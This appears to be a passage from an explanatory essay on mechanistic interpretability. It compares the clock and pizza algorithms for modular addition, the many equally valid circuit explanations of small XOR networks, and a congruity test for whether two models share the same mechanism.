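For each candidate answer c, the network outputs a score, and the candidate with the highest score is its answer. If the inputs are a and b, the scores are:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

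Here w is the angle between the positions of consecutive numbers, which is 30° on an ordinary clock. Both scores are highest when c is the correct sum. The extra factor in the pizza score is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. It is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect which one scores highest unless it is zero.

| Sum on a clock face | Clock score for the right answer | Pizza score for the right answer |
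|---|---|---|
| 12 + 1 = 1 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 11 + 2 = 1 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| 12 + 6 = 6 | 1.00 | 0 |

With 59 numbers on a circle, no two are exactly opposite, and the extra factor never falls below about 0.027. The networks also used several circles with the numbers in different orders, so a pair far apart on one circle could be closer on another. Both algorithms can therefore get all 3,481 possible sums right, and a complete record of right and wrong answers wouldn't distinguish them.

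The output scores can distinguish them. Zhong and colleagues compared a standard network with one whose attention they had fixed so that it couldn't help with multiplication. For each network, they calculated how much the correct answer's score varied among pairs with the same difference a − b, then divided that by how much it varied among all pairs. A ratio near 0 means that the score depends mostly on the difference, as it would under the pizza algorithm. The ratio was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for the standard one.

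They also altered the networks so that only one circle remained. The network with fixed attention then got only 32.8% of the sums right and failed completely for certain differences between the two numbers being added, whereas the standard network's accuracy didn't depend on the difference. For three circles in the fixed-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores. The clock formula explained about 75%, which might have looked convincing without the pizza formula for comparison.

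Even the full set of scores doesn't determine every step of the computation. A network could produce the pizza algorithm's scores by adding the angles as a clock does, then multiplying the resulting scores by the pizza factor. Zhong and colleagues define the pizza algorithm by its pattern of scores because the circuits that produce this pattern in trained networks vary and can be complicated.

For more direct evidence, they measured whether small changes to the internal representations of the two numbers had the same effect on the scores. The effects should be the same if the network averages the two representations, but generally not if it multiplies them. The similarity was 99% for the network with fixed attention and 33% for the standard one.

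Not all networks used one of these two algorithms. Some may have combined them, and only about a third of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles. Others placed them along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the analysis of those networks for later work.

### Several explanations inside one network

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out a network's algorithm from its internal activity. This can settle some questions that answers alone cannot, such as whether the taxi model correctly represented its position where two routes met. But the same internal evidence can support several complete explanations.

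Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. In their main example, a network with two hidden layers of three neurons learned XOR, a logical rule whose output is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR from simpler operations, such as:

- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

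The researchers looked for explanations in two ways. In the circuit-first search, they ran every possible circuit (a part of the network that connects the inputs to the output) by itself and kept the ones that always gave the right answer. They then listed all the ways to interpret the neurons in these circuits as logical operations consistent with the neurons' activity.

The algorithm-first search started with two algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that could be carrying out their intermediate steps. Each possible match was tested by changing an intermediate value in the algorithm, making the corresponding change in the network, and checking whether the outputs still agreed. Only matches that passed every test were kept.

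| Search | Result |
|---|---|
| Circuit first | 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 interpretations each |
| Algorithm first | 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm |

The circuit-first search therefore produced about 45,500 explanations of a network with six hidden neurons. The researchers repeated the experiment with other networks and logical rules, and the number of explanations increased with network size. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. No network had just one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had just one algorithm match.

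These counts probably make the disagreement look larger than it is. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they differ only in which neurons carry out the same algorithm. Some of the perfect circuits may also consist of a smaller perfect circuit plus connections that make no difference. And if two separate circuits can each compute XOR, the network may be using both, just as the addition networks used several circles at once. But the two algorithms in the second search are different explanations, and both passed the strictest test.

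The task may also be unusually ambiguous. Apart from a little noise, two binary inputs give a neuron only four combinations to respond to, so many logical labels will fit its activity. Training a network on several rules at once reduced the number of explanations, but the effect levelled off after about four rules.

To see whether the problem also occurs in larger networks, Méloux and colleagues trained one to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They couldn't search the whole network, but they found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. This shows that a larger network can contain many valid circuits, but it doesn't show that they would all have different interpretations. Nobody could run the same exhaustive search on a large language model.

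### Testing whether two models share an explanation

It may be easier to find out whether two models work in the same way than to describe how either of them works. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, treat two interpretations as equivalent if every model that fits one also fits the other. Their test, which they call congruity, approximates this in three steps:

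1. Find the components of each model that don't affect its behaviour on the task, and change them to make variants that should still have the same interpretation.
2. Measure how similar two models are inside by how well a linear transformation converts one model's internal activity into the other's.
3. Check whether each model is more similar to its own variants than to the other model.

Congruity is 0 if each model is always more similar to its own variants, and 1 if this happens only half the time, as it would by chance.

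The researchers first tried this on networks whose algorithms they knew. Each network had to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. The researchers wrote four procedures that sort the list and two that count to detect duplicates, then built 100 different networks for each procedure. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. Congruity averaged 0.43 among the sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting procedures, so it distinguished the two kinds of procedure despite their similar accuracy.

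Sun and Toneva then tested two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Earlier studies had found that models used similar circuits for this task within each family but different circuits across the two families. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them, which is consistent with those findings. Sun and Toneva couldn't fully explain why a few pairs of models from different families had unexpectedly high values.

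If the test is reliable, researchers could study a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one. Sun and Toneva suggest doing this with Pythia models of 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters. But the language-model results are weaker evidence than those from the hand-built networks. Models in the same family have similar designs and training, which could make their internal activity similar even if their algorithms differed. The test also requires researchers to know which components don't matter, and Sun and Toneva identified these using circuits from earlier studies. If a model has several perfect circuits, as Méloux and colleagues' networks did, the result might depend on which one researchers use.

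### Whether the remaining differences matter

For some purposes, it doesn't matter which explanation is right. Someone who only needs correct sums modulo 59 can check all 3,481 of them and ignore the algorithm. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that explanations can be useful for prediction and control even if they aren't unique. Physicists, for instance, use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Anderson similarly defended psychological models. A model can still make false predictions when equivalent models exist, and if it does, those models are wrong too.

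This defence is less helpful if someone plans to change the system. The clock and pizza networks gave the same answers until the researchers removed some of their circles. Anyone deciding which parts of a network to remove would need to know which algorithm it used.

Two explanations may also describe the same process at different levels of detail. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clock and pizza networks both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how remainders can identify a number. For example, 14 is the only whole number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 4 when divided by 5.

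In the pizza network, one group of neurons favours answers spaced about four apart, and other groups favour different spacings. The network adds the groups' scores, and the correct answer gets the highest total. The clock network combines groups of neurons in the same way. The two accounts agree at this level, but the shared description doesn't predict which sums each network will get wrong after losing a circle.

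This argument works less well against the XOR results, because Méloux and colleagues compared explanations that were all at the level of logical operations. At a higher level, the competing explanations all describe a network that computes XOR, but that description only restates the network's behaviour.

Where the differences do matter, further interventions can rule out some explanations. Keeping only one circle gave good evidence for the pizza algorithm, because the two algorithms would fail in different ways. In the XOR network, however, both algorithms passed every intervention test. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard, under which an explanation must also account for the components it leaves out. A circuit that works by itself would fail this standard if removing other parts of the network changed the network's behaviour.

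Interventions can also mislead. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that an intervention may activate pathways that the network doesn't normally use. Wu and colleagues replied that an explanation found this way can still predict and control the model's behaviour. That is a good reason to use the explanation for control, but not to believe that the network works that way without the intervention.

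Simplicity is another reason to prefer one explanation over another. Simplicity counts against Anderson's rival account if the mind really has to translate every list into a picture and back. But Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one, and they doubt that an extra neuron justifies rejecting an otherwise equally good circuit. Training also doesn't necessarily produce the simplest algorithm.

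A network's design and training can indicate which algorithms it is likely to learn. Zhong and colleagues varied how much their networks could use attention. Networks with little attention tended to learn the pizza algorithm, and networks with more tended to learn the clock algorithm. In wider networks, this shift happened at a higher level of attention. These results fit the explanation that the clock algorithm depends on multiplication. Near the switching point, however, the design doesn't reliably indicate which algorithm a particular network has learned.

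Knowing what was in the training data can show that a model didn't recall an answer, as with the new problems written to match GSM8k, but it doesn't show which method the model used instead.
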